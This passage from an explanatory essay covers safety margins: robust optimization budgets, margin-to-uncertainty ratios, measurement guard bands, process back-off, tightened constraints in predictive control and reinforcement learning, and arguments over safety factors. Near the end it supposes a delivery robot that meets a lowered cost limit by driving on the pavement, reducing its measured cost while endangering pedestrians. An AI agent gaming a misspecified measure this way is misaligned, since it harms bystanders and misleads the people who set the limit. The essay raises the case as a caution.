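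Protecting against every combination of errors can make the solution only slightly worse, as it did for the NETLIB problems, but it can also be wasteful. Suppose a lorry carries 200 crates, each of which could be up to 2 kg heavier than its label. To be certain of staying within the weight limit, the driver would have to leave 400 kg unused, even though the crates are very unlikely to all be 2 kg too heavy.

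*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) lets the designer choose a budget, Γ, the number of quantities that can take their worst values at the same time. The plan is certain to hold if no more than Γ of them differ from their expected values. If more do, it still holds with high probability, provided the errors are independent and equally likely to be in either direction.

To keep the chance of a violation below 1%, the approximate budget for N uncertain quantities is:

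Γ ≈ 1 + 2.33√N

For the 200 crates, Γ is about 34, so leaving 68 kg unused is enough. Γ grows more slowly than the number of crates because some crates are lighter than their labels and offset the heavy ones. With 2,000 uncertain quantities, Γ is 105, about 5% of them. With only five, the designer has to protect against all five.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a similar loading problem with 200 items to choose from, whose weights could each be wrong by up to 10%. Full protection against overloading reduced the value of the cargo by 5.5%, while allowing up to a 0.57% chance of overloading reduced it by only 1.54%.

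They also tried PILOT4, the most fragile of the NETLIB problems, with errors of up to 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%, and accepting a 2.3% chance of violation only reduced that to 6.9%. Each constraint had at most 29 uncertain numbers, so errors were less likely to cancel out.

The designer therefore needs to know the range of each quantity and whether the errors are independent. If a faulty scale had made every crate's label 2 kg too low, the load would be 400 kg too heavy, and a reserve of 68 kg would not be enough. Bertsimas and Sim offer a version of their method for errors with shared causes, in which the budget is a number of causes instead of a number of quantities. With one shared cause, the driver again has to reserve the full 400 kg.

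### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

Some systems are impossible to test in full. After bans on nuclear testing, scientists at US weapons laboratories could no longer explode a weapon to check that it worked. In the late 1990s, they developed *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), which compares the margin in a computer simulation with the uncertainty of its result:

margin M = distance between the best estimate and the limit

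uncertainty U = how far the true value could be from the best estimate

A ratio M/U of 1 means that uncertainty could use up the entire margin. Studies of nuclear weapons have cited acceptable ratios from 2 to 10.

For the vehicle, suppose the best estimate of the deceleration is 5 m/s², but it could be as low as 4 m/s²:

| Speed | Estimated stopping distance | Distance at 4 m/s² | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
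| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 28.1 m | 17.5 m | 5.6 m | 3.1 |
| 18 m/s | 32.4 m | 40.5 m | 7.6 m | 8.1 m | 0.9 |

The ratio falls quickly because driving faster both reduces the margin and increases the uncertainty. At 18 m/s, the vehicle seems to have 7.6 m to spare but could still hit the obstacle.

The uncertainty includes both natural variation, such as gusts of wind, and gaps in knowledge, such as doubts about the simulation's equations. More tests can reduce the gaps in knowledge but not the natural variation, so analysts try to estimate the two separately. The limit itself may also be uncertain. For example, a weapons scientist may not know exactly how well a component has to perform for the weapon to work.

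QMU has no standard procedure, and two teams can define U differently. If U is one standard deviation and the errors are normal, M/U is the reliability index, so a ratio of 2 means a failure probability of about 2 in 100. If U is two standard deviations, the same ratio means about 3 in 100,000. If U is a firm upper bound on the error, any ratio above 1 is enough. Anyone who sets a minimum ratio therefore has to specify how to calculate U.

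## Applying a stricter limit than the official one

An organization can also keep a safety margin by setting itself a stricter limit than the official one. A testing laboratory may accept an item only if its reading clears the legal limit by some margin. A chemical plant may run a reactor slightly below its maximum temperature, and an AI developer can train an agent to a stricter safety limit than the agent has to meet. The right margin depends on how far the true value could be from the measured or target value.

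### Guard bands

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reproduces JCGM 106, an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement. In the guide, the *tolerance limit* applies to the item's true value and the *acceptance limit* to the reading. The *guard band* is the interval between them.

Under *simple acceptance*, the two limits are the same, so an item with a reading exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of failing the requirement. Under *guarded acceptance*, the acceptance limit is stricter. If the requirement is a maximum, the formula is:

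acceptance limit = tolerance limit − k × u

Here u is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and k depends on the risk the user accepts for an item exactly at the acceptance limit. The value of k is 1.28 for a risk of 10%, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. If the requirement is a minimum, the user adds k × u instead of subtracting it.

*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits laboratories, gives the example of a garden shredder. The owner wants to avoid branches thicker than 50 mm and measures them with a calliper whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 mm. To keep the risk of accepting a thicker branch to 10%, the owner should accept only branches that measure 50 − 1.28 × 5 = 43.6 mm or less.

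ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, describes a guard band in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) as basically "a safety factor built into the measurement decision process". The size of the guard band depends on the instrument. With a calliper whose errors had a standard deviation of only 1 mm, the shredder's owner could accept branches up to 48.7 mm. Two laboratories with different instruments can therefore reach different verdicts on the same item. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by setting one guard band for all its laboratories, based on the largest uncertainty it allows them.

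Anti-doping laboratories put the guard band on the other side of the limit to avoid accusing innocent athletes. Police do the same with speeding tickets. In an example from OIML, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar's errors have a standard deviation of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more. This rule lets some speeding drivers go, and a safety inspector who used it would approve items that were probably unsafe.

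Before adding a guard band, a laboratory should check whether the official limit already allows for measurement error. UKAS accepts a standard's statement that its limit takes uncertainty into account only if the standard explains how, for example by specifying the largest uncertainty that a laboratory's measurements may have.

### Good items that fail

Any acceptance limit carries some chance of accepting a bad item, called the *consumer's risk*, and some chance of rejecting a good one, called the *producer's risk*. For a given instrument and production process, moving the limit to reduce one risk increases the other.

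OIML illustrates this with a factory that makes 1,500-ohm resistors. The true resistance has to be within 0.2 ohms of that figure, but the machine's output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% of the resistors are bad. The factory tests them with a meter whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.04 ohms, and accepts only readings within 0.18 ohms of the target. Out of 100 resistors, the average result is:

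| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good resistors | 83 | 7 |
| Bad resistors | 1 | 9 |

Only about 1% of the resistors that the factory ships are bad, but seven of the 16 that it throws away are good.

Most of the improvement comes from testing the resistors at all. By OIML's formulas, a test with no guard band accepts about two bad resistors and rejects about four good ones. Adding the guard band stops roughly one more bad resistor but rejects about three more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if shipping a bad resistor costs at least three or four times as much as scrapping a good one. If a faulty part could kill someone, the factory would want a much wider guard band.

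### The component with a reading of 60

In the earlier example of a component with a safety reading of 60, components with true scores below 60 were harmful, and the instrument's errors had a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the buyer wants a component right at the acceptance limit to have at most a 5% chance of being unsafe. The simple formula gives:

60 + 1.645 × 5 = 68.2

This ignores what the buyer knows about the batch, whose true scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. High readings in such a batch are partly luck, so the limit should be higher. If A is the acceptance limit:

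1. A component with a reading of A has an expected true score of 50 + 0.8 × (A − 50), because 80% of the variance in the readings is real.
2. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 4.47.
3. For a 5% risk, the expected true score must be 60 + 1.645 × 4.47 = 67.36.
4. The acceptance limit is therefore 50 + 17.36/0.8 = 71.7.

At a reading of 68.2, the expected true score is 64.6, and the component has a 15% chance of being unsafe, three times what the buyer intended. OIML gives formulas for including information about the batch, but notes that many assessments leave it out. Leaving it out means assuming that the inspector knew almost nothing about the item before measuring it. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar item, but not for one from this batch, 84% of which is unsafe.

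The stricter limits reject many good components. Out of 10,000 components, about 1,590 are truly safe, and the results are roughly:

| Acceptance limit | Risk for a component at the limit | Unsafe components accepted | Safe components rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 610 | 350 |
| 68.2 | 15% | 30 | 1,100 |
| 71.7 | 5% | 5 | 1,330 |

With a limit of 71.7, the buyer rejects 84% of the safe components. Whether that is necessary depends on how the buyer chooses. With a limit of 68.2, only about 6% of accepted components are unsafe, which might satisfy someone who buys the whole accepted batch. But someone who picks the best performer is likely to choose a component near the limit, where the risk of it being unsafe is 15%.

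Even 71.7 can be too low if good performance is a sign of poor safety. In the earlier example, one component's performance of 45 was more typical of a true safety score of 55. That component would need a safety reading of about 80 for the risk to be 5%.

A better instrument reduces both kinds of mistake. If its errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 5, the acceptance limit for a 5% risk would fall from 71.7 to 64.9, and the buyer would reject about 850 safe components instead of 1,330.

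Retesting has a similar effect. ILAC describes a rule with four outcomes, in which an item that meets the official limit but falls inside the guard band gets a "conditional pass". The buyer could test such components again and average the two readings. If the errors are independent, that average needs to be only 67.4. Using the higher of the two readings would favor errors that make a component look better than it is, and would raise the risk above 5%.

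### Back-off in process plants

A chemical plant usually makes the most money when it operates at one or more of its limits. But temperatures, pressures and flows fluctuate, so a plant set to run exactly at a limit would keep crossing it. Engineers therefore aim for a point some distance inside the limit, and call this distance the *back-off*. Haarsaker, in *Dynamic backoff*, gives the example of a tank that must stay below the temperature at which its contents explode.

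Calculating a back-off is similar to calculating a guard band. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200°C, and its temperature is normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of 4°C. To exceed the limit only 0.1% of the time, the operator needs a back-off of 3.09 × 4 = 12.4°C, which makes the target 187.6°C.

Better control makes the fluctuations smaller, so the operator can aim closer to the limit. If a new controller responds faster to changes in the incoming material and halves the standard deviation to 2°C, the target can rise to 193.8°C without the reactor exceeding 200°C any more often.

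The operator has then used the whole improvement to increase production. If the new controller failed and the fluctuations returned to their old size, the reactor would be above 200°C about 6% of the time. With the old target of 187.6°C, the figure would still be 0.1%.

According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the best back-off depends on how the plant responds to changes, the type and size of the expected disturbances, and the control system. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) recommends setting a plant's production rate at its bottleneck, because the controller can then hold the bottleneck close to its limit with the smallest back-off. Haarsaker suggests varying the back-off over time, so the plant runs closer to the limit when disturbances are small.

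Operators can weigh the cost of a safety margin against the cost of breaking the limit. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) considers an antibody manufacturer that must reject any product in which less than 35% has a particular sugar structure. In simulation, a controller that aimed for exactly 35% often fell short because of disturbances. The researchers added a filter that changes the controller's commands when it predicts a shortfall. They also recommend a margin, since no filter can foresee every disturbance. They judge the result by a single economic loss that combines the cost of falling short with the cost of operating away from 35%.

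### Tightening limits along a forecast

A controller that uses *model predictive control* plans several steps ahead. It forecasts how the system will respond to different commands, chooses the best sequence that stays within the limits, carries out the first command and then plans again. Forecast errors can build up, so later steps need a larger margin than earlier ones.

Suppose a vehicle's controller plans its position for the next five seconds and must not go beyond 40 m. In any one second, wind and slopes can push the vehicle up to 1 m away from its forecast position. If nothing corrects these errors, they add up. If the vehicle's steering and brakes instead remove half of the existing error every second, the total never reaches 2 m. The controller has to plan with these limits:

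| Seconds ahead | Limit without correction | Limit with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 m | 39 m |
| 2 | 38 m | 38.5 m |
| 3 | 37 m | 38.25 m |
| 4 | 36 m | 38.13 m |
| 5 | 35 m | 38.06 m |

*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes two widely used ways of setting these margins. In one, the margin at each step covers the errors that could have built up by then, as in the table. In the other, the controller always uses the largest margin it could ever need, which here would mean a limit of 38 m at every step. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the growing margin to a two-wheeled balancing robot and compares the margin's shape to a funnel.

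The margins can become large if errors compound. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) includes a drone model in which an existing error can grow by 5% at every step while new errors are added. The margin on each side grows from about 0.15 units after one step to 9.4 after 29. By then, the margins take up 31% of the width of one allowed range and 37% of another. The researchers stopped the forecast at 30 steps to balance looking further ahead against losing more of the allowed range. They note that correcting the errors with feedback could make the margins grow much more slowly.

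Engineers who can't calculate the worst error can choose a back-off by testing. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a validation procedure that bounds how likely the real system is to break its limits with a given back-off. The paper does not tighten the limits on the commands, since these typically represent physical limits that the equipment cannot exceed, such as a valve being fully open.

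### Lowering the cost limit in reinforcement learning

A cost limit usually caps an average, so a reinforcement learning agent can meet it even when many of its episodes (single runs of the task) exceed it. Lowering the limit helps, but is an inefficient way to control single episodes. A developer who knows only that costs cannot be negative would have to lower the limit on the average to 1.25 to guarantee that at most 5% of episodes exceed 25, and few useful agents could meet that limit.

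A developer can instead limit the probability that an episode exceeds the limit. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) does this for agents that control chemical processes. It tightens each limit by a back-off so that the agent meets the original limit with a chosen probability. Larger back-offs make violations rarer but reduce the reward, just as they reduce a plant's production.

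Theorists also lower the limit to make up for violations during training. Triple-Q, a 2022 algorithm by Wei, Liu and Ying that Fan and colleagues cite, guarantees zero violation in this sense if training is long enough. The general argument is fairly simple:

1. Suppose that, over 10,000 training episodes, an algorithm's total cost exceeds the total allowed by at most 5,000. That is an average of 0.5 per episode.
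2. The developer lowers the limit from 25 to 24.5. Even if the algorithm exceeds the new limit by 0.5 on average, it still meets the original one.
3. To find the price, suppose that a cautious policy has an average cost of 15. Using it 5% of the time, and the best policy under the original limit the other 95%, gives an average cost of at most 24.5.
4. The best policy under the lower limit must earn at least as much as this mixture. If the original best policy earns a reward of 30 and the cautious one earns 10, the lower limit costs at most 5% of the difference, or 1 unit of reward.

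In many such proofs, the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so longer training needs a smaller reduction in the limit. But "zero violation" refers to the total, so an agent could cause serious harm in early episodes and offset it in the total with later episodes that stay below the limit.

Recent experiments show how close to the limit trained agents end up. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared their new training method, CSPO, with 11 others on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. These are four of the results for PointGoal, in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards:

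| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| APPO | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| IPO | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| CPO | 22.6 | 26.9 |

All four costs are within 3 units of the limit, and two are above it. The figures are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so they reflect the worst episodes even less than ordinary averages would.

Belouadah and colleagues identify the winner with the two-step rule. On CarGoal, a similar task, PPO-Lag earned slightly more reward than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1), but it did not count because its cost of 26.8 was over the limit. A method gains nothing in this comparison by reducing its cost from 24 to 15. CSPO adds its extra correction only when the agent is over the limit, so the correction does not push the agent to stay well below it.

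A developer who wants a margin can give CSPO a stricter limit than the official one. Belouadah and colleagues trained it on PointGoal under several limits and report that it adapted to stricter ones while its reward kept growing steadily. This suggests that lowering the limit can produce a predictable margin, at least for the average cost on that task.

Fan and colleagues have the opposite aim, and treat an unused cost allowance as missed reward. They prove that if the changes that increase reward also tend to increase cost, an agent slightly below the limit can gain reward by using part of its remaining allowance. Doing so is sensible if the limit already includes a safety margin, but it removes the agent's only protection if harm begins at the limit.

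The two aims are compatible if the developer chooses the margin first. For example, a developer could lower the limit from 25 to 20 and then use Fan and colleagues' method to keep the cost close to 20. The agent would use its full allowance and still leave the 5 units that the developer had set aside as a margin.

### When the measure is wrong

A stricter limit protects against errors whose size people can estimate. OIML's method assumes that the laboratory has corrected every known systematic error, such as a scale that always reads too high. An unknown systematic error can use up most of the guard band. If the instrument in the component example reads 5 points too high and nobody notices, a component with a reading of 71.7 has a 23% chance of being unsafe instead of 5%.

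OIML also separates measurement uncertainty from *completeness uncertainty*, which comes from risks that nobody has analysed. A guard band covers only measurement uncertainty. Suppose the safety score measures how much load a component can bear, but most failures in service come from corrosion. If strength and corrosion resistance are unrelated, raising the acceptance limit from 60 to 71.7 would reject most of the strong components without making the accepted ones any less likely to corrode.

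Lowering a cost limit has the same weakness, and can even increase the harm. If a delivery robot's cost counts only collisions with parked cars, the robot might learn to meet a lower limit by driving on the pavement, further from the cars. This would reduce its measured cost but put pedestrians in more danger.

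## Choosing between a factor, a margin and a stricter limit

A factor of safety, a design margin and a stricter internal limit can all give the same answer. For the vehicle that must stop within 40 m, a factor of 1.3 on stopping distance, a margin that allows overruns on 1% of stops, and an internal limit of 30.7 m all give a speed of about 17.5 m/s. The methods differ in how people arrive at the number and in how it changes when the facts change.

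### The vehicle under each method

Suppose the operator believes the brakes' deceleration is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². To stop within 40 m from a speed v, the vehicle needs a deceleration of v²/80. An internal limit of 35 m allows a speed of 18.7 m/s, which needs 4.375 m/s². That is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the vehicle overruns the 40 m on 10.6% of its stops.

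The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a true standard deviation of 1 m/s², which nobody has noticed.

| Method | Speed | Overruns if the standard deviation is 0.5 | Overruns if it is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 20 m/s | 50% | 50% |
| Internal limit of 35 m | 18.7 m/s | 10.6% | 26.6% |
| Design margin for 1% overruns | 17.5 m/s | 1% | 12.2% |
| Factor of 1.5 on distance | 16.3 m/s | 0.04% | 4.8% |

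The ranking depends on the sizes chosen, so it isn't evidence that factors are safer than stricter limits. A factor of 1.1 would have allowed a speed of 19.1 m/s, with overruns on 18% of stops. An internal limit of 25 m would have been safer than the factor of 1.5.

If the operator has misjudged the uncertainty, overruns under the design margin are 12 times as common as the intended 1%. Under the factor of 1.5, they are more than 100 times as common as predicted, although they are still the rarest in the table because the factor left the largest gap. The reliability of a predicted rate as low as 0.04% depends on how accurately the operator has estimated the spread.

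If the operator discovers the mistake, recalculating the design margin gives a new speed of 14.6 m/s, which brings overruns back to 1%, but the factor and the internal limit stay the same until somebody decides to change them. The design margin also adjusts when conditions improve. If more consistent brakes reduced the standard deviation to 0.25 m/s², it would allow 18.8 m/s, while the factor would still allow only 16.3 m/s.

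Hansson notes that some fields add a fixed amount instead of using a factor, as air traffic rules do with the minimum distance between aircraft. If the obstacle were 160 m away instead of 40 m, an operator who still kept 5 m in reserve would overrun on 38% of stops. Variation in the brakes changes the stopping distance by a percentage, so it amounts to more metres over a longer distance. With a factor of 1.5, overruns would stay at 0.04%.

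A fixed margin works better for errors that are the same size at every distance. If the sensor that locates the obstacle can be wrong by 3 m, a factor of 1.5 leaves plenty of room when the obstacle is 40 m away, but only 2 m when it is 6 m away, which is less than the error.

### What each method needs, covers and costs

Anyone can set an internal limit of 35 m without knowing much about brakes, but the remaining risk is then unknown. Using a factor requires an estimate of the expected stopping distance. Setting a design margin also requires the spread of stopping distances and, if the accepted risk is small, the shape of their distribution.

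In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) describe these rules as ways of drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete data. They see a factor as a method for reaching a decision, not a definition of the right one. They link its use to simplicity and to situations where people cannot or will not postpone a judgement. That is a fair reason to use a factor early in a project, but a weaker reason to keep it after the data have arrived.

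The physical gap protects against anything that lengthens the stop, including causes nobody planned for. At 17.5 m/s the vehicle has 9.3 m in reserve. This margin was calculated for weak brakes alone, but it also covers a driver who brakes half a second late, which uses 8.8 m, as long as the brakes perform normally. Only about 0.5 m is then left for weak brakes.

None of the three methods gives much protection against a mechanic who fits the wrong brakes. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk of structural failure, because gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public.

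At 20 m/s, the vehicle takes 500 seconds to travel 10 km. The internal limit adds 35 seconds, the design margin 71 and the factor 112. Unnecessary caution is harder to notice when it is hidden in the inputs. In *Re-evaluating safety risks of multifunctional dikes with a probabilistic risk framework*, Marijnissen, Kok and colleagues (2019) note that assessors often use conservative estimates for dikes also used for housing or nature conservation. If several inputs are pessimistic at once, the gap may be much larger than anyone intended, and the money spent on it could have gone to a weaker dike.

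Internal limits and factors are easy to check, because an inspector can measure the average stopping distance over a few tests and compare it with 35 m, or with 40 m divided by the factor. Confirming a 1% overrun rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 stops without an overrun. Estimating the standard deviation takes fewer tests, but after 30 stops the true value could still be a third higher than the measured one, which would make the overrun rate about 4% instead of 1%.

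Safety factors multiply, so if a brake supplier and an operator each apply 1.5 without telling the other, the total is 2.25 and the speed falls to 13.3 m/s. Margins for independent errors can be combined into one that is smaller than their sum, because two large errors rarely coincide. Suppose the road surface adds a second source of variation, also with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Adding two separate 1% margins would limit the speed to 14.6 m/s. A single margin based on the combined standard deviation of 0.71 m/s² would allow 16.4 m/s with a 1% risk.

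Margins on separate parts must be calculated differently if one weak part can cause a disaster. *Reliability-based partial factors for flood defenses* (2020) describes large levee systems as having little or no redundancy. If the allowed probability of failure for a system of 100 independent sections is 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit for each section is only about 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Should probabilities replace factors?

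The case for replacing safety factors begins with the variation in load and strength, which makes their ratio vary too. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single value of the safety factor therefore has no engineering significance, except to mark roughly the middle of that ratio's distribution. It calls the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety.

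There is good evidence for the first claim. The steel rod example showed that the same factor of 1.5 can go with very different chances of breaking. *AI-assisted reliability-based design framework for tunnel concrete linings in weak rocks* reports a lining with an estimated probability of failure of more than 38%, even though its factor was 1.11, which nominally leaves 11% to spare.

The second claim is harder to defend because engineers can calculate the probability in more than one reasonable way. According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, two probabilistic codes can be about equally justifiable and still imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. The paper proposes a standard code, which would make the results consistent but would not make them correct.

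Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. With the reasoning that Hansson had set out in 2006, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers can estimate the probability of some dangers, such as the failure of a familiar component. They cannot meaningfully do so for others, such as an unknown way of failing or people's reactions to a new design. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later.
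2. A calculated probability of failure covers only the dangers that somebody managed to put into the calculation.
3. The dangers left out can do just as much harm, so designers are equally responsible for them.
4. A safety factor gives some protection against both kinds of danger.
5. Designers therefore still need factors after they have calculated a probability.
6. Probabilities are better for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. An operator can use them to compare better brakes with a better road surface.

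Critics are most likely to reject the second premise. Vrouwenvelder writes that a Bayesian analysis, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, although in practice engineers also rely on other safety concepts. On this view, the analysis can include the possibility that a calculation is wrong. Hansson replies that it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for its own possible errors.

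Hansson describes a ship that a risk analysis has shown to be practically unsinkable. According to the analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved and should therefore be left out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous. The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people on board, because people believed its watertight compartments made it unsinkable.

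A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose 3,000 people are on board, lifeboats would save them all and cost $3 million, and the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million. The lifeboats then cost $1 billion per life saved, on average. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the real chance of sinking is 1 in 100. The cost falls to about $10 million per life.

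So probabilities can include doubt about the calculation, but that doubt then determines almost the whole answer, and the 1% was a guess. The strongest point in favour of Doorn and Hansson is that a result can look precise but depend on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

The fourth premise doesn't always hold. Hansson lists five things that safety factors are supposed to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials, imperfect theories of how a part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Extra strength helps with these only when the problem is a lack of strength. A bridge with twice the necessary steel is no safer against a ship that blocks the river, and a stronger hull doesn't replace lifeboats. The argument also supports only keeping some protection beyond what the calculation requires, and doesn't show whether the factor should be 1.4, 1.5 or 2.

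Many engineers already use both probabilistic calculations and safety factors. Since 2017, Dutch standards for the main flood defences have set maximum probabilities of flooding, and assessors can check a levee with a full probabilistic calculation or with partial factors. For foundations, the method varies by region. *Shallow foundation design* lists North America, Japan and the Netherlands as users of reliability-based design, and the European Union and the United Kingdom as users of partial factors. Most other places use a single overall factor.

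### Maximizing safety instead of performance

All these methods keep the two-step rule and move its cutoff. The alternative is to change what the chooser maximizes. If p is the lowest acceptable performance, the reversed rule is:

maximize s(x) subject to f(x) ≥ p

Suppose the vehicle's timetable requires at least 15 m/s. The safest speed that meets it is exactly 15 m/s, at which the vehicle overruns on about 6 stops in a million, or on 1.4% of stops if the standard deviation is really 1 m/s². This speed leaves no slack in the timetable, so a short delay makes the vehicle late. Giving up that slack for a lower risk of overrunning is worthwhile if being late is only an inconvenience.

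The reversed rule doesn't guarantee safety. If the timetable required 19 m/s, the safest allowed speed would be 19 m/s, with overruns on 16% of stops. Anyone who uses this rule should also keep the safety cutoff, and may then find that no option meets both the requirement and the cutoff.

A. D. Roy proposed a related rule for investors in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets", a paper in Econometrica's *Volume 20, Issue 3* (1952). The investor names the lowest return they can tolerate and picks the portfolio least likely to fall below it. If returns are normally distributed, that is the portfolio with the highest value of:

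(expected return − lowest tolerable return)/standard deviation

This has the same form as the reliability index. Suppose the investor can tolerate a loss of 5%. One portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, which gives a ratio of 0.75 and a 23% chance of a larger loss. Another has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 8%, which gives a ratio of 1.375 and about an 8% chance of a larger loss, so Roy's rule selects it.

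Under Roy's rule, the vehicle without a timetable would stay parked. But an investor who needs a return of at least 2% cannot avoid failure by holding cash if cash pays 1%. The rule also ignores the size of a failure, so if the limit is a loss of 5%, losing 6% counts the same as losing 60%.

### Robust satisficing

Roy's rule needs probabilities. For people who don't have them, *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) recommends robust satisficing. This means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then picking the option that would still achieve it despite the largest errors in the estimates.

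The main example is a student choosing between two American colleges, Brown and Swarthmore, to study field biology. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown would still be satisfactory after one of them left. The student can see this without knowing how likely professors are to leave.

Ben-Haim had already turned the idea into a mathematical method, *info-gap decision theory*. For the vehicle, the best estimate of the deceleration is 5 m/s², and the requirement is to stop within 40 m. The robustness of a speed is how far the deceleration can fall below the estimate before the vehicle overruns:

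robustness = 5 − v²/80

Robustness is zero at 20 m/s, 2.2 m/s² at 15 m/s and 3.75 m/s² at 10 m/s. An option that, by the estimates, only just meets its requirement always has zero robustness, which is a good reason to distrust the option the two-step rule selects. If the timetable requires 15 m/s, the robust satisficer drives at 15 m/s.

One of the two objections Sniedovich (2007) makes in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* is that info-gap theory is not new. The statistician Abraham Wald had already proposed *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. If one envelope holds $201 or $202 and another might hold $2 or as much as $500 million, someone using maximin takes the first, because it holds at least $201.

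Sniedovich proves that info-gap theory is a special case of maximizing the worst-case payoff. The decision maker picks an option and a size of error. The worst-case payoff is that size if the option still meets its requirement under the most harmful error up to that size, and zero if it doesn't. Maximizing this payoff gives the info-gap answer.

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish their rule from "minimax" because people sometimes cannot say what the worst outcome is, and because the rule is meant to give a good-enough result across many possible futures. The proof shows that the mathematics is still the same, but whether the method is new matters little to someone setting a safety margin.

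The other objection is more serious. Robustness is measured outward from the best estimate, so it can be misleading when that estimate is poor. Suppose a machine is expected to run at 100 revolutions per minute. One mounting is safe from 90 to 110. Another is safe at every speed from 0 to 500, except between 105 and 107, where it vibrates dangerously. The first has a robustness of 10 and the second only 5, so the first ranks higher under info-gap theory. If the machine could run at any speed up to 500, the second would be a much better choice. The method is therefore better suited to a vehicle with tested brakes than to a technology that nobody understands.

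*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) asks whether robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities, as used in a related method from the RAND Corporation. The method simulates many possible futures and looks for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. To say that a policy works in "most" futures, an analyst has to count or weight them, and giving every future the same weight looks much like giving each one the same probability.

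They also warn that the rule, read loosely, lets people choose a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are satisfactory. In reply, they suggest treating robustness as a minimum requirement and using other grounds to choose among the options that meet it.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for what counts as satisfactory over one that depends on the best available option. With a relative standard, adding a new option can make an old one unacceptable, even though the old one hasn't changed. They also point out that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nothing better was available. Both points support a fixed safety cutoff.

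### Rewarding slack

Another way to change the rule is to give slack a price, w, and add its value to performance. For the vehicle, the score would be:

v + w(40 − v²/10)

If each metre of stopping distance carries a penalty of w m/s, the best speed is 5/w, as long as the vehicle can still stop within 40 m. With a penalty of 0.3 m/s per metre, that speed is 16.7 m/s, which leaves 12.2 m of slack. The penalty has an effect only if it exceeds the multiplier, which was 0.25 for this cutoff. Otherwise the vehicle stays at 20 m/s and has no slack.

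In linear problems, a reward for staying under the limit either leaves the best plan unchanged or makes it jump to a different one. The chemical plant's best plan earned £26,000 a day and used its whole fumes allowance of 10 kg. The multiplier on that limit was £1,000 per kg, so a reward of £999 for each unused kilogram would not change the plan. At £1,001, the best plan switches to 8 tonnes of the first product and none of the second, which leaves 2 kg unused and earns £24,000 before the reward. No reward per kilogram makes a plan with 1 kg unused the only best one.

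A reward for slack can also keep encouraging safety that nobody needs. If the operator stops the reward after 10 m of slack, the best speed at a reward rate of 0.3 is 17.3 m/s, which uses exactly 30 m. An internal limit of 30 m would give the same speed more simply.

Rewarding slack makes the most sense when extra safety beyond the cutoff is still valuable and people can agree on how valuable. It brings back the trade-off between risk and benefit that cutoffs are meant to avoid, so the cutoff should stay in place too. Because the reward depends on measured slack, it also favours options whose safety is overestimated.

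### Picking any acceptable option

The simplest change is to stop maximizing altogether. In the earlier model, a buyer chose from 100 options whose safety and performance scores added up to at most 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, a random acceptable option compares with the best performer as follows:

| Choice | Average slack | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random acceptable option | 0.17 | 0.17 |
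| Best performer of 100 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The random pick has about four times as much slack as the best performer, an average of 0.17 compared with 0.044, but gives up nearly 60% of the performance. Its average slack also doesn't shrink as the list grows. However, about one random pick in six has less than 0.044.

In this model, a buyer who only wants distance from the cutoff does better by tightening it and still choosing the best performer. With the cutoff raised to about 0.62, the average slack would also be 0.17, but the average performance would be 0.29 instead of 0.17, and the slack would never be less than 0.12.

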